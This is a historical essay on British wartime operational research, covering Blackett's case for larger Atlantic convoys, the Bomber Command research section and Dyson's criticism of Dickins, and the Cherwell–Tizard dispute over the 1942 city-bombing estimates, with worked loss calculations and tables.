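The Admiralty thought large convoys more dangerous than small ones. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Admiralty considered about forty merchant ships the best size and did not permit more than sixty. McCue suspects that this doctrine came partly from the old fear of risking too many ships together, which had once led people to oppose convoys altogether.

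The Admiralty also had a rough rule that a convoy of N merchant ships needed 3 + N/10 escorts. Nobody seemed to know where the rule came from, and Blackett pointed out that it contradicted the belief that large convoys were more dangerous, since in that case they would have needed more escorts per ship. Under the rule, a convoy of twenty ships got five escorts, or one for every four ships, while a convoy of sixty got nine, or fewer than one for every six. Three convoys of twenty sailing together with their own escorts would have had fifteen.

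The group's original task was to measure how effective the escorts and aircraft were. When it sorted the losses of the previous two years by convoy size, it found that convoys of fewer than forty ships, averaging 32, had lost 2.5 per cent of their ships, while convoys of more than forty, averaging 54, had lost 1.1 per cent. The large convoys had nearly 70 per cent more ships on average, but lost about 0.6 of a ship each, compared with 0.8 for the small ones.

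### Why larger convoys did not lose more ships

To sink a ship in convoy, a U-boat had to find the convoy, get past the escorts and hit its target. The group examined each step separately.

A convoy of sixty ships is not much easier to find than a convoy of forty. Lookouts often saw smoke, which was visible up to 40 miles away, before they saw any ship. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy report, gives an example in which each ship makes smoke a tenth of the time. At least one ship is then smoking 98.5 per cent of the time in a convoy of forty and 99.8 per cent in a convoy of sixty. Putting the same ships into fewer, larger convoys therefore gives U-boats fewer chances to find any of them.

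A U-boat close enough to fire already had more targets than it could use. The American chapter gives the example of a shot from 2,000 yards to one side of a large convoy. Each ship is 140 yards long and the ships in a column are 800 yards apart, so a torpedo crossing a column at random has a 140/800, or 0.175, chance of hitting one. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards can cross three columns, which gives it a 1 − (1 − 0.175)³, or 0.44, chance of a hit. Four torpedoes average about 1.8 hits and might sink one ship or slightly more. Adding columns on the far side of the convoy does not change these odds, because the torpedoes never reach them. In the American records of wolf-pack attacks (attacks by a group of U-boats) in 1941 and 1942, each U-boat sank an average of 0.7 to 1.2 ships in convoys of fifteen or more, with no clear trend as convoy size increased.

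Escorts guarded the perimeter of a convoy, while the merchant ships filled its interior. If the spacing and shape stay the same, the area grows in proportion to the number of ships, but the perimeter grows in proportion to the square root of that number. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, compare one large convoy with four small ones. The large convoy has four times the ships and escorts of each small one but only twice the perimeter, so each escort has half as much of it to watch. They assume that a U-boat's chance of getting through is inversely proportional to the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. McCue says that Blackett had the statistics first and that another analyst later supplied the perimeter argument.

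### 120 ships in three convoys and in two

The American chapter also gives realistic figures for an example. Between August 1942 and January 1943, 94 North Atlantic convoys averaging 39 ships lost 117 ships, or 1.24 per convoy. Suppose 120 ships sail in three convoys of forty, and each convoy loses ships at this rate. Each convoy's escorts guard a ring 32 miles long, about the length the chapter implies for a night attack. If the same ships sail in two convoys of sixty, each ring is √(60/40), or 1.22, times as long, which is 39 miles.

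| | Three convoys of 40 | Two of 60, escorts set by the rule | Two of 60, sharing all the original escorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts in total | 21 | 18 | 21 |
| Miles of ring for each escort | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Expected number of ships sunk | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Share of the 120 ships | 3.1 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 1.7 per cent |

Most of the gain comes from giving the U-boats two convoys to find instead of three. The larger convoys are slightly better screened even with three fewer escorts in total. If those three escorts sail with them, losses fall by 46 per cent. Blackett, as quoted by HistoryNet, expected convoys 50 per cent larger to halve the total number of sinkings. The calculation comes close to that only if the three spare escorts join the larger convoys.

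The calculation assumes that U-boats are no more likely to sight a convoy of sixty ships than one of forty. A more cautious version uses the American chapter's rule of thumb that sighting range grows as the cube root of the number of ships. A convoy of sixty is then visible from 14 per cent farther away than one of forty, and the last figure rises from 2.0 ships to 2.3, still well below 3.7.

With fewer convoys, each could also have a larger share of the available aircraft. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) notes that Blackett's report on convoy size covered the value of very long-range aircraft too. The American chapter put ships, escorts and flying hours into one comparison and concluded that a ship in a convoy of ninety ran about a tenth of the risk of a ship in a convoy of thirty. It multiplied three separately estimated effects, two of them read off curves drawn through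 sparse data, so the finding that larger convoys were safer is more reliable than the figure of a tenth.

### What the evidence could support

The difference between 2.5 and 1.1 per cent might have had causes other than convoy size. In the American figures for late 1942, fast eastbound convoys lost 1.3 per cent of their ships and slow ones 4.6 per cent, although both averaged about forty ships. If the large convoys in Blackett's records were more often fast ones, speed accounted for part of their safety. The difference was also rather larger than the group's explanation predicts. If a convoy of 54 ships lost the same number as one of 32, its loss rate would have been about 1.5 per cent, and the slightly denser screen under the escort rule would have lowered it only to 1.4 per cent.

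The Admiralty did not permit convoys of more than sixty ships, so the records contained almost no evidence of how a convoy of eighty or a hundred would fare. The group could use statistics to show that the Admiralty was wrong to prefer forty ships to fifty-five. To argue for convoys of more than sixty, it also needed a reason to expect the pattern to continue, which the arguments about torpedoes and perimeters provided.

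Blackett expected the Admiralty to be reluctant, so the group spent several weeks strengthening its case. Captured U-boat men were a valuable source, presumably because they knew what happened between sighting a convoy and firing at it. According to McCue, Blackett also tested his own conviction before settling on the recommendation by asking himself which size of convoy he would want his children to be in if they had to cross to America.

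The American chapter later supported Blackett. Among 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943, those of 10 to 29 ships lost an average of 0.9 ships each and those of 50 to 69 lost 1.0. Losses were too few, according to the chapter, for "unquestionable statistical significance". The data also cover some of the same months as Blackett's records, so they are not a fully independent check.

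### The cost of delay

The decision was the Admiralty's, and it ordered larger convoys in the spring of 1943 after what Blackett called "some weeks of earnest argument". Convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing the Atlantic. The earlier change to a shallow setting for depth charges had taken about a year.

The 94 convoys of late 1942 and January 1943 lost almost twenty ships a month. If making convoys half as large again would have cut these losses by 36 to 46 per cent, as in the example, each month of delay in enlarging them meant losing seven to nine more ships, with their cargoes and many of their crews. A year's delay at that rate would have meant losing close to a hundred.

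Most of the delay came before the Admiralty began debating convoy size. Blackett had been there since the end of 1941, and the records he needed were accumulating all that time, but nobody had asked him about the subject. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (Waters, 2023) describes an earlier missed opportunity, a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in peacetime. The Admiralty printed it early in 1918 but ignored it, and Waters, then a Naval Staff historian, found it in the vaults after the Second World War. Blackett's group had an advantage over a printed paper because its members were there to answer objections. A veto would have been poorly suited to their purpose, since they wanted the navy to start doing something new.

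Convoy losses fell dramatically after the change, as McCue writes, but new radar, more escorts and better air cover arrived in the same months. At the start of May 1943, U-boats attacked a convoy of 42 ships, about the size the Admiralty had always preferred. They sank at least twelve of the ships, but the Germans lost seven U-boats, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, the U-boats' commander, regarded the battle as a defeat. He withdrew his wolf packs from the North Atlantic later that month, and they never attacked with the same intensity again. The very large convoys therefore never faced the kind of attack they were meant to survive.

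### Blackett's test for a recommendation

Blackett held that an analyst should recommend an action only if he would take it himself in the executive's place. An analyst who was not convinced should keep silent rather than bring a commander academic doubts.

There are good reasons for this rule. The officers who arranged the sailings had to choose a size for the next convoy. If their advisers had reported only that large convoys might be safer but that the data fell short of proof, the limit of sixty would have stayed in place, although nobody had proved that limit was right either. The rule also makes the adviser imagine giving the order, which partly substitutes for the responsibility he does not carry. If Schonland had pictured himself sending the aircrews, he might have noticed that his scheme for bombing a path through a minefield left them out.

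But the question about the children was narrower than the rule, because a father wants the safest ship, whereas the Admiralty also had to get cargo across. In late 1942 a convoy left on each of the main routes about every eight days. Convoys half as large again would have left every twelve days, and since a ship waits on average for half the interval, each ship would have spent about two more days in port. On the American chapter's illustrative 25-day trip, this reduces the cargo carried by about 7 per cent. The larger convoys in that example save only 1.1 to 1.4 per cent of the ships on each crossing, but the benefit accumulates because the ships saved can keep carrying cargo. If no new ships are built, it takes five to seven crossings for the fleet's monthly cargo to match what it would have carried in smaller convoys. Larger convoys were still the right choice for a long war, but an analyst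 who recommended them on that basis was also judging how long the war would last and how badly the country needed supplies that month, which were judgements for the Admiralty.

The Germans might also change their tactics. The argument about torpedoes assumed that U-boats would keep slipping through the escort screen to fire at individual ships from close range. In September 1940 the Admiralty's own anti-submarine division had described "browning", in which U-boats stay about 8,000 yards from the centre of the convoy and fire salvoes into the whole mass. One type of German torpedo could run 13,000 yards, far enough to cross every column. A convoy four times as large looks twice as dense from the side, so each torpedo is twice as likely to hit a ship, and escorts close to the convoy cannot prevent it.

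Lloyd and colleagues simulated such an attack on SC 107, a convoy of 42 ships that had lost fifteen over several days in November 1942. Sixteen simulated U-boats sank 29 ships in a single attack, or 1.8 each, against 1.1 for each of the fourteen U-boats in the real battle. They conclude that browning, which the Germans never adopted, would have overturned the case for large convoys. Their own scaling does not fully support this, because large convoys would still be fewer and so harder to find. If the 120 ships sailed in two convoys rather than three, losses would still be about 18 per cent lower, although this advantage could disappear if more U-boats gathered around each convoy.

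This doubt was not academic in Blackett's sense, because the naval staff could use it to decide what to watch for and when to reconsider, even though it gave the Admiralty no reason to keep convoys small in the spring of 1943. An analyst can follow Blackett's rule and still pass the doubt on, by recommending larger convoys and adding that the navy should reconsider if U-boats start firing from outside the screen. Larnder's rule that analysts should state in a long report how reliable its findings were is closer to this approach than a rule of silence is.

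The group's silence while it strengthened its case is the hardest part of the rule to defend. Convoys kept sailing under the old limit during those weeks, which probably meant about two more ships lost each week. If the group had said early on that large convoys were probably safer, and given rough odds, the Admiralty could have decided whether to wait for more certainty. It could have raised the limit to seventy at once and lowered it again if losses grew, although a handful of convoys would have proved little either way. Blackett may well have judged his audience correctly, since officers who had rejected a half-finished case might have been slower to accept the finished one. An adviser who can only persuade has good reason to wait until he can win the argument, even when the person in charge would be better off hearing the tentative conclusion sooner.

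## Bomber Command: advice refused and advice withheld

Blackett's group held back its advice on convoys for some weeks, but the Admiralty did get it. The physicist Freeman Dyson later charged that unwelcome advice never reached the commander of RAF Bomber Command, which attacked Germany mostly by night. Dyson had joined the command's operational research section in July 1943, aged nineteen, and he blamed Basil Dickins, the civil servant who led it.

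On paper, Dickins had nearly everything Blackett had asked for in 1941. He reported to the senior air staff officer and later to the deputy commander, and could see the commander-in-chief, Air Chief Marshal Sir Arthur Harris, at any time. He advised Harris from the time Harris arrived in February 1942 until the end of the war. His section, which had 48 scientific officers by 1944, was meant to raise the number of bombs on target for each aircraft lost.

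### Dyson's charge

Dyson (2006), in *A Failure of Intelligence*, compared Dickins with Blackett. Blackett was a famous physicist with a safe university post, so he could threaten to resign if the navy ignored him, and the admirals respected him as a former naval officer. Dickins had no standing outside the civil service, and Dyson thought his career depended on pleasing Harris. Dickins therefore gave Harris "information rather than advice" and never seriously questioned his tactics or strategy. In a 1998 interview, *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, Dyson called Dickins "a very spineless character".

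Dyson's best evidence is an incident he witnessed and described in his 1979 memoir, extracts of which appear in 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*. A sergeant brought Dickins a map of where the bombs had fallen in a raid on Frankfurt, with a three-mile circle around the aiming point. Dickins remarked that very few bombs were inside the circle and told her to change it to five miles before the map went to Harris.

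If bombs scatter around the aiming point in a bell-shaped pattern and 30 per cent land within three miles, 63 per cent land within five. The share outside five miles is 0.7 raised to the power 25/9 (the ratio of the two circles' areas), or 0.37. Harris could have worked this out from the map's scale. But three miles was the command's usual standard, and a busy man comparing this map with earlier ones would have thought the raid twice as accurate as it was.

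Dyson's explanation for Dickins's caution is plausible but incomplete. Harold Larnder was no more famous than Dickins, yet he told his scientists at Coastal Command to write forcefully. The commander's temperament may have mattered as much as the adviser's reputation.

### What Harris did with the section's reports

Harris wrote after the war that many problems would have been insoluble without the section, and that solving others by trial and error would have led to aircrew deaths. This does not answer Dyson, because a commander might praise a section that never displeased him. Dickins's statement that Harris always welcomed frank opinions, even unasked, is no more independent. *Operational Research in R.A.F. Bomber Command*, from Kelly's History, says that Dickins wrote the section's 700-page report in 1945, and that the Air Ministry relied mainly on such reports for its official history.

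The minutes that officers wrote on the section's reports at the time are better evidence. The historian Randall Wakelam (2011), in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, found several that contradict Dyson. In July 1942 the section reviewed twelve attacks on Essen and reported that the defences were so fierce that only the most determined crews were likely to reach the aiming point. The head of operations replied that this proved "the inefficacy of our present methods", and Harris ordered his groups to study the report and brief their crews from it. In January 1943 the section reported that even expert crews sometimes failed to find the target, and Harris told his deputy, Sir Robert Saundby, to deal with the technical problems.

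Harris therefore received bad news in writing before Dyson arrived, and he acted on it. But these reports were about how to hit cities, which Harris wanted to do better, so he could act on them without giving up anything he believed in.

Harris also used the section's figures against other people's plans. On 31 December 1943 he asked Saundby for a paper on what the bombers could do for the invasion of France, and told him to emphasise that they were generally ineffective against small targets. About six weeks later Harris cited the section's calculations in opposing a plan to bomb French and Belgian railways. The command would need 110 sorties (flights by single aircraft) to wreck a 50-acre railway yard using Oboe, its most accurate radar aid, or well over 1,000 using another radar, H2S.

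The results suggest that the section had not produced the numbers its commander wanted. After the first attacks on railway yards, it raised its estimate of the bombs required by 43 per cent. Its original figures had therefore been too optimistic to help Harris's case. His conclusion was still too pessimistic, because seven of the eleven yards in the study needed no further attack.

### Concentrating the bombers

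The section's most successful advice on losses concerned the timing of raids. In 1941 bombers found their own way to the target, and German ground stations used radar to guide night fighters towards them one at a time. As losses rose, the air staff asked the section whether the bombers would be safer arriving close together. The scientists compared raids on similar targets in similar weather and found strong signs that they would be.

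The section recommended that at least 50 bombers an hour reach the target when the moon was down, and at least 80 when it was high, because a ground station could guide only so many fighters an hour. If, for illustration, guiding a fighter to a bomber took ten minutes, the station could arrange six interceptions an hour. Each bomber's chance of interception would then be 30 per cent if twenty passed in an hour, but 7.5 per cent if eighty did. Headquarters ordered the recommended densities "with some trepidation", according to the Air Ministry, but by the end of the war densities were ten times greater.

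Crews feared collisions. In May 1942, while planning a thousand-bomber raid on Cologne, Harris asked how many to expect and wanted an immediate answer. The section had no recorded collisions to work from. But the number of collisions per hour rises with the square of the density, because doubling the number of bombers doubles both the aircraft at risk and the aircraft each of them might hit. The section could therefore use the absence of recorded collisions in earlier, less dense raids to set a rough upper limit for a denser one. It forecast no more than one collision an hour and about five cases of a bomb hitting another aircraft. One bomber was lost in a collision during the raid.

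Dyson later worked on the same question. He found seven cases in which heavy bombers had collided over Germany and returned home. Over England, three collisions were fatal for every one that was not, so he estimated 21 fatal collisions over Germany. These would have destroyed 42 aircraft in about 60,000 sorties, or 0.07 per cent. The section's official reports gave a more cautious limit of 0.2 per cent. Total losses were about 5 per cent, so even the higher figure supported flying close together, and Harris ordered the crews to close up.

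After July 1943, when the bombers began dropping metallised strips called Window to confuse German radar, the section recommended raising the density of raids from ten aircraft a minute to thirty. Other evidence supports its reasoning. 429sqn.ca's *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45* attributes 2,278 night losses from July 1942 onwards to fighters and only 112 to non-enemy causes, mainly collisions, although it leaves 2,072 unexplained. Hudson's *Against All Odds* analysed 1,623 sorties by three squadrons and found that an extra hundred aircraft on a raid was associated with a loss rate one to two percentage points lower. Hudson's finding is only weak support, because a large raid was not always dense.

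This advice met little resistance because the air staff had asked for it and it required Harris to overrule his crews' fears rather than change his own mind.

### The proposal to remove the gun turrets

Reuben Smeed, Dyson's chief at the section, led its work on bomber losses. They concluded that the command should remove two gun turrets, with their machinery and ammunition, from every heavy bomber and reduce the crew from seven to five. Dyson recalled that this would have made the aircraft 50 miles an hour faster, so they would have spent less time over Germany.

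Part of the evidence came from Dyson's study of whether experience helped crews survive. A tour of duty was thirty operations, which only about a quarter of crews survived, and the command told crews that their chances improved after the first few. Dyson could not test this by comparing total losses, because some raids and some types of aircraft were more dangerous than others, so he compared experienced and inexperienced crews on the same operation. For each comparison, he calculated how many of the lost crews would have been experienced if experience made no difference, subtracted this from the actual number, and added up the differences over all the raids.

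For example, suppose that 80 of 200 Lancasters on a raid have experienced crews and the Germans shoot down ten. If experience makes no difference, about four of the ten should have experienced crews, but chance will typically move that number by 1.5 either way, so one raid proves little. Across a hundred such raids, the expected number is 400 and the typical variation is only 15. If experience lowered the risk enough to bring the 400 down to 360, the difference would be well outside that variation.

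Dyson found no benefit from experience. He does not report how many raids he used, so it is unclear how small a benefit he could have detected. The Air Ministry describes a 1942 study that found the opposite. Among Halifax pilots who went missing, those with fewer than three introductory trips had lasted about two main operations, while those with six had lasted about eight. The study left out pilots who survived, which makes it hard to interpret. But later reports for two of the command's groups again identified inexperience as the main contributor to losses. In his memoir, Dyson accepts that experience helped in 1942 but says the benefit had disappeared by 1944.

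He and Smeed inferred that German fighters were killing crews who never saw them. Most of the airmen who had been shot down and made their way home told Smeed the same thing. The Germans had fitted fighters with upward-firing guns, so a pilot could attack from underneath, where the bomber's gunners could not see him.

Dyson gives conflicting accounts of what the section knew about these guns. In the memoir, he says that "upward-firing guns" was the section's own theory at the time. In *Failure to provide defence for pilots*, another part of the 1998 interview, he says that the scientists discovered the guns only after the war, and calls this "our own stupidity". If the interview is right, the proposal rested on a guess that something unseen was killing crews, without an explanation of how.

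Even if Dyson was right about experience, the gunners may still have been useful, because the threat of return fire might have kept fighters from making simpler attacks from behind. No. 5 Group encouraged its gunners to fire first at suspected fighters, and the section's scientists concluded that being too ready to do so had increased the risk of attack. That was a reason for gunners to hold their fire, but not necessarily a reason to leave them at home. The obvious test was to send some bombers without turrets on the same raids as the others and compare their losses by Dyson's method.

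The expected gain in speed also looks too high. At constant engine power, the cube of an aircraft's speed is roughly inversely proportional to its drag at a given airspeed. A loaded bomber flying at about 200 miles an hour would therefore have to lose 49 per cent of its drag, or 1 − (200/250)³, to reach 250. Two turrets are unlikely to have caused half the drag of a heavy bomber.

But the proposal did not need the full 50 miles an hour, because a bomber with a crew of five puts fewer lives at risk. The table assumes that losses were 5 per cent with turrets and, except in the last row, were proportional to time over Germany.

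| | Bombers lost per 1,000 sorties | Men aboard them |
|---|---|---|
| With turrets | 50 | 350 |
| Without, 50 miles an hour faster | 40 | 200 |
| Without, 20 miles an hour faster | 45 | 227 |
| Without, if losses rose by 40 per cent | 70 | 350 |

The loss rate could have risen from 5 to 7 per cent without the change putting more men aboard lost aircraft. But the command measured success by bombs on target per aircraft lost, so it would have counted such a rise as a serious failure. The five men still flying would also have been in more danger. Scientists could estimate these effects, but Harris had to weigh them.

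According to Dyson, Harris never got the chance to decide on the idea. Dyson and Smeed took it to Dickins, who "never had the courage to push the issue seriously" with the commander. That wording leaves open whether Dickins mentioned it. In the memoir, Dyson says he learned that his chief disapproved of the idea, which suggests he heard about the reaction from somebody else. Neither account says that Harris refused.

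The Air Ministry's long chapter on the section describes a different proposal about the same turrets. The scientists found that 2,000 rounds were enough for a rear turret in 99 per cent of combats, although there was room for 10,000, and recommended carrying 3,000 to save weight. The chapter does not mention removing turrets, so the only source for that proposal, the speed the bombers would have gained and Dickins's reaction is Dyson's memory, in accounts he gave more than thirty years later.

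Dyson's memory was not always consistent. His office mate Mike O'Loughlin campaigned to enlarge the Lancaster's escape hatch, which was two inches narrower than the Halifax's. Dyson's memoir says that O'Loughlin "ultimately" succeeded, but in *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, also from the 1998 interview, Dyson says that he had not succeeded by the end of the war. A second source, the Air Ministry, indicates that someone was passing on awkward findings about the aircraft. It records that the section found that 11 per cent of missing Lancaster crewmen survived as prisoners, against 29 per cent from Halifaxes, and suggested redesigning the hatches to prevent jamming.

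Harris wanted better-armed turrets, so Dyson's view that he "might even have listened" about them seems doubtful. Knifton (2020), in *Bomber Harris, not a happy man (3)*, quotes Harris accusing those responsible for turrets of "an extraordinary disregard" for his command's requirements. The RAF ordered 600 turrets with heavier guns in June 1944.

Harris could presumably have ordered a trial in a few squadrons himself, but changing every bomber would have required the Ministry of Aircraft Production, which was slow. In April 1943 the command demanded equipment to fill fuel tanks with nitrogen so that they would not explode. The work had the highest priority, but the first aircraft with the equipment did not fly on operations until a year later. Removing equipment should have been quicker than installing it, but even prompt approval might not have saved the thousands of men Dyson had in mind.

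### Advice that was refused

The clearest refusal concerned how the raids were routed and organised. By the winter of 1943 German fighters were getting in among the bombers, which flew in one long stream to one target. The section had worried for some time that the attacks were too predictable, and it recommended smaller forces or widely separated routes, with more diversions. Headquarters saw the merit of this but, according to the Air Ministry, did not want to change until it was sure the old tactics had stopped working. Harris ordered the change only after several heavy losses. By Dyson's count, the command lost 492 bombers in sixteen attacks on Berlin that winter.

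Harris appears quicker in Wakelam's documents. Dickins sent Saundby a review of tactics on 10 February 1944, Harris approved it on 25 February, and the command issued the new tactics on 22 March. Both accounts can be true if the section had raised the matter before February. But on 30 March the command sent 795 bombers to Nuremberg on a route with a straight leg of about 250 miles and no diversions. About 95 did not return. Wakelam thinks following the scientists' recommendations might have saved many of the crews.

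The scientists could have stopped the Nuremberg raid if they had held a veto over raid plans and been willing to use it. Requiring their sign-off might have been enough, because Harris would have had to override a specific objection that afternoon and put his name to the decision. The drawbacks would have been delay and mistaken refusals in a command that chose its targets daily according to the weather. The scientists' analysis also had gaps. According to the Air Ministry, they would probably have understood the rising losses sooner if their maps had shown the movements of the German fighters alongside the plan of each raid.

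### Advice that was softened or held back

If Dyson is right about the bomb map and the turrets, a veto would not have helped in either case. Dickins would presumably have held it, and if he hesitated to show Harris a bad result, he would not have used a veto to stop Harris's operations.

A right of recorded dissent might have helped Smeed get around Dickins. He could have sent Harris the case for removing the turrets, with Dickins's objections attached, and Harris would have had to answer it. Larnder's rules at Coastal Command already required scientists to attach the comments of the branches they criticised, but nothing comparable protected a junior scientist from his own chief. Smeed would still have needed assurance that he would not lose his job for using the right, since Dyson's explanation for Dickins's silence applied equally to anyone below Dickins.

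### The question nobody asked the section

Bomber Command's operational research section did not study whether the Command should attack cities. The Air Ministry says that the section did not try to study policy on target systems, and that a department of the Ministry of Home Security assessed the damage to the German economy. The contents list in the Laurier Military History Archive's *Operational Research in Bomber Command* shows 21 chapters on subjects such as navigation, tactics and losses, and none on bombing policy.

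The measure of bombs on target per aircraft lost did not assess the choice of target. If the scientists doubled it, Harris could do twice as much damage to a city for each bomber he lost, but it did not show whether the damage was bringing Germany closer to defeat. Dyson said in 1998 that the command needed somebody to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong. *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* (1997) goes further, arguing that misapplied operational research helped to justify the bombing of cities.

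A veto over policy could have stopped the campaign only if the scientists had wanted to stop it. Dyson still believed for some months after the Hamburg firestorm of July 1943 that such attacks could work, and he says that the failure became clear to him only in early 1944. In 1942, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had argued for bombing cities, and Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had chaired a government committee on air warfare, had challenged his figures. The effect of a veto would therefore have depended largely on who held it. A scientist who favoured the campaign could have used it to stop bombers from being diverted to other work.

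It would also have been hard to justify giving scientists such a power. The policy came from the Air Ministry, which in February 1942, the month Harris took over, directed the command to focus on the morale of the civilian population, especially industrial workers. Ministers answered to Parliament for the war, and Dyson recalled that most of the British public supported the bombing. The scientists could establish where the bombs fell, but their training did not qualify them to decide for everyone else whether it was right to kill civilians in the hope of ending the war sooner, or whether to spend about a quarter of the country's war effort on bombing.

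This does not make the policy right. Dyson estimated that the bombing killed about 400,000 Germans, none of whom could vote in Britain. But ministers had a better claim to overrule the Air Ministry than a section of civil servants and students at Harris's headquarters did. The scientists lacked the freedom to study the policy and send their findings to those ministers without Harris's permission.

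## Lord Cherwell and Solly Zuckerman: advisers with power behind them

Lord Cherwell, born Frederick Lindemann, was an Oxford physicist who had advised Churchill since before the war and could write to ministers about bombing without anyone's permission. In March 1942 he sent the Prime Minister a case for destroying German housing. Two years later Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had become an expert on bomb damage, drew up the plan for attacking railways before the Allied landings in Normandy. Neither man could give orders to aircraft, so formally both were advisers, like the scientists at Bomber Command. But Cherwell had Churchill's support, and Zuckerman had the support of Air Chief Marshal Sir Arthur Tedder, deputy supreme commander for the invasion.

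### Cherwell's place beside Churchill

When Churchill took over the Admiralty in September 1939, he created a statistical branch and put Lindemann in charge. Officials protested that every department already had statisticians. According to the historian Nahum (2022), Churchill expected departments to pad their figures with safety margins and wanted numbers they had not altered. He took Lindemann with him when he became Prime Minister. The branch's staff cajoled civil servants for figures or bypassed them. Lindemann spent almost every weekend at Chequers, the Prime Minister's country house, where the two men discussed the war until three in the morning.

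Lindemann could also turn advice into something close to an instruction. The catalogue of his papers at the Centre for Scientific Archives describes minutes to Churchill that often came with a draft for Churchill to sign and send to the minister concerned. If Churchill signed, the minister received Lindemann's opinion as a message from the Prime Minister. Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, held no ministerial office until the end of 1942, when Churchill made him Paymaster General.

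This access could be useful. In 1941 Cherwell prompted D. M. Bensusan-Butt, of the War Cabinet secretariat, to examine photographs taken on bombing raids. Butt found that fewer than a third of the aircraft that attacked had come within five miles of the target. Senior RAF officers disputed the statistics but had to respond to them.

### The paper of 30 March 1942

Cherwell gave Churchill a simple way to estimate what bombing could do. He started from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, where a ton of bombs on a built-up area had demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. A new bomber would fly about fourteen operations in its lifetime and carry about three tons each time, or roughly 40 tons. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. Some 22 million Germans lived in 58 towns of more than 100,000 people. Cherwell thought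 crews with modern equipment should find these towns easy to hit.

Ten thousand bombers would drop 400,000 tons at 40 tons each, and Cherwell assumed that half would fall on the towns. At 100 to 200 people a ton, those 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Only 22 million people lived in the towns, so he concluded that the great majority would lose their homes.

This multiplication assumes every ton would hit houses still standing. If the bombs fell at random, more and more would land on ruins, and the share of people made homeless would be 1 − e^(−20/22), or 60 per cent, at the lower rate and 1 − e^(−40/22), or 84 per cent, at the higher. Homelessness on either scale would still have been a catastrophe, so the correction barely weakens his case.

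Cherwell's argument that destroying houses would make Germany lose the war was weaker. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed. Hull had shown signs of strain with only a tenth of its houses demolished, and he expected bombing to do ten times as much harm to each of the 58 German towns. He had little doubt that this would "break the spirit of the people."

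Cherwell's data came from a survey of Birmingham and Hull that Zuckerman was directing with the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Their report appeared on 8 April, nine days after Cherwell's paper. They had found anxiety, but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on the health of either town. Bernal (1961), in *Letter, J.D. Bernal to the 'Times', 27/4/61*, said Cherwell concluded from this that if morale and production in Birmingham had held up fairly well, German cities needed much heavier bombing. Zuckerman (1961), in *Letter, SZ to J.D. Bernal, 30/4/61*, thought Bernal unfair to Cherwell, and added that he had suggested the survey because the bombing of Germany was so ineffective.

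If Bernal was right about the reasoning, almost no result could have counted against it, because if a town's morale did not break, the conclusion was that it needed more bombs. Cherwell was also predicting the effect of damage far heavier than any in his records. Blackett's group later went beyond its own records when it recommended convoys of more than sixty ships, but it could explain why the pattern should continue. Cherwell had no comparable explanation of how ten times the damage would turn anxiety into collapse.

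### Tizard's and Blackett's objections

Sir Henry Tizard replied on 20 April. The official programme, less the aircraft promised to Coastal Command, came to 8,115 bombers, but factories usually delivered about 85 per cent of what they promised, so he expected 7,000. He pointed out that if all of them flew their fourteen operations by mid-1943, all would be lost by then, and Bomber Command would be no stronger than when it started. He considered that unthinkable, so some of the bombs they would drop over their lifetimes had to fall after Cherwell's deadline. Tizard also doubted that crews flying at night against heavy defences would put more than a quarter of their bombs on the towns.

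| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers built by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons dropped by then | 400,000 | About 200,000 |
| Share falling on the towns | Half | A quarter |
| Tons falling on the towns | 200,000 | 50,000 at most |
| People made homeless, at Cherwell's rate per ton | 20 to 40 million | 5 to 10 million |

Tizard expected an effect three or four times as great as the Germans had produced in Hull and Birmingham, which he said would be most damaging but not decisive. Blackett, newly at the Admiralty, thought Cherwell's estimate was six times too high. Writers usually say Tizard thought it was five times too high, as the politician Robert Boothby did in a memoir quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard*. The tonnages in Tizard's memorandum differ from Cherwell's by a factor of four, although Tizard's figure of 50,000 tons was an upper limit.

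Cherwell partly conceded the numbers but kept his conclusion. He told Tizard that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to spare Churchill the arithmetic, and that even the weight of bombs Tizard estimated would be "catastrophic". Tizard wrote to the Air Secretary, Sir Archibald Sinclair, that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy, but feared that Britain would attempt it with too small a force and meanwhile lose the war at sea. Zuckerman (1961), in *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead, 2/5/61*, concluded from this correspondence that Tizard had not been against the offensive at all.

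### Ten times too high?

Boothby also wrote that the post-war bombing survey had shown the estimate to be ten times too high. That figure has a doubtful history. Blackett gave it in a lecture in memory of Tizard in February 1960, and the novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow used it in lectures at Harvard that autumn. Cherwell's biographer, Birkenhead (1961), in *Letter, Earl of Birkenhead to SZ, 6/6/61*, was sure that Snow had taken it from Blackett. Zuckerman (1961), in *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead, 20/5/61*, reported that the US Strategic Bombing Survey's volume on housing contained nothing about an overestimate by Cherwell. However, according to the file description in the Zuckerman Archive's *CSA. Correspondence with the Earl of Birkenhead* (1961), both men were looking for material to support Cherwell. Blackett may also have had evidence that they did not know about.

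Snow's account complicates the comparison, because a ratio between two figures means little unless both measure the same thing. In a passage reproduced by the quotation site justquotes, he described a claim that bombing could destroy half of all the houses in towns of more than 50,000 people. Cherwell's paper was about people made homeless in towns of more than 100,000.

American investigators estimated after the war that bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless. Cherwell had forecast about 20 million by the middle of 1943, nearly three times as many, even though the American estimate covers two more years of war and includes the damage done by American bombers. The number homeless by mid-1943 must have been far smaller, so his forecast may have been ten times too high. Much of that error would have come from overestimating the tonnage that would be dropped rather than the damage each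 ton would do.

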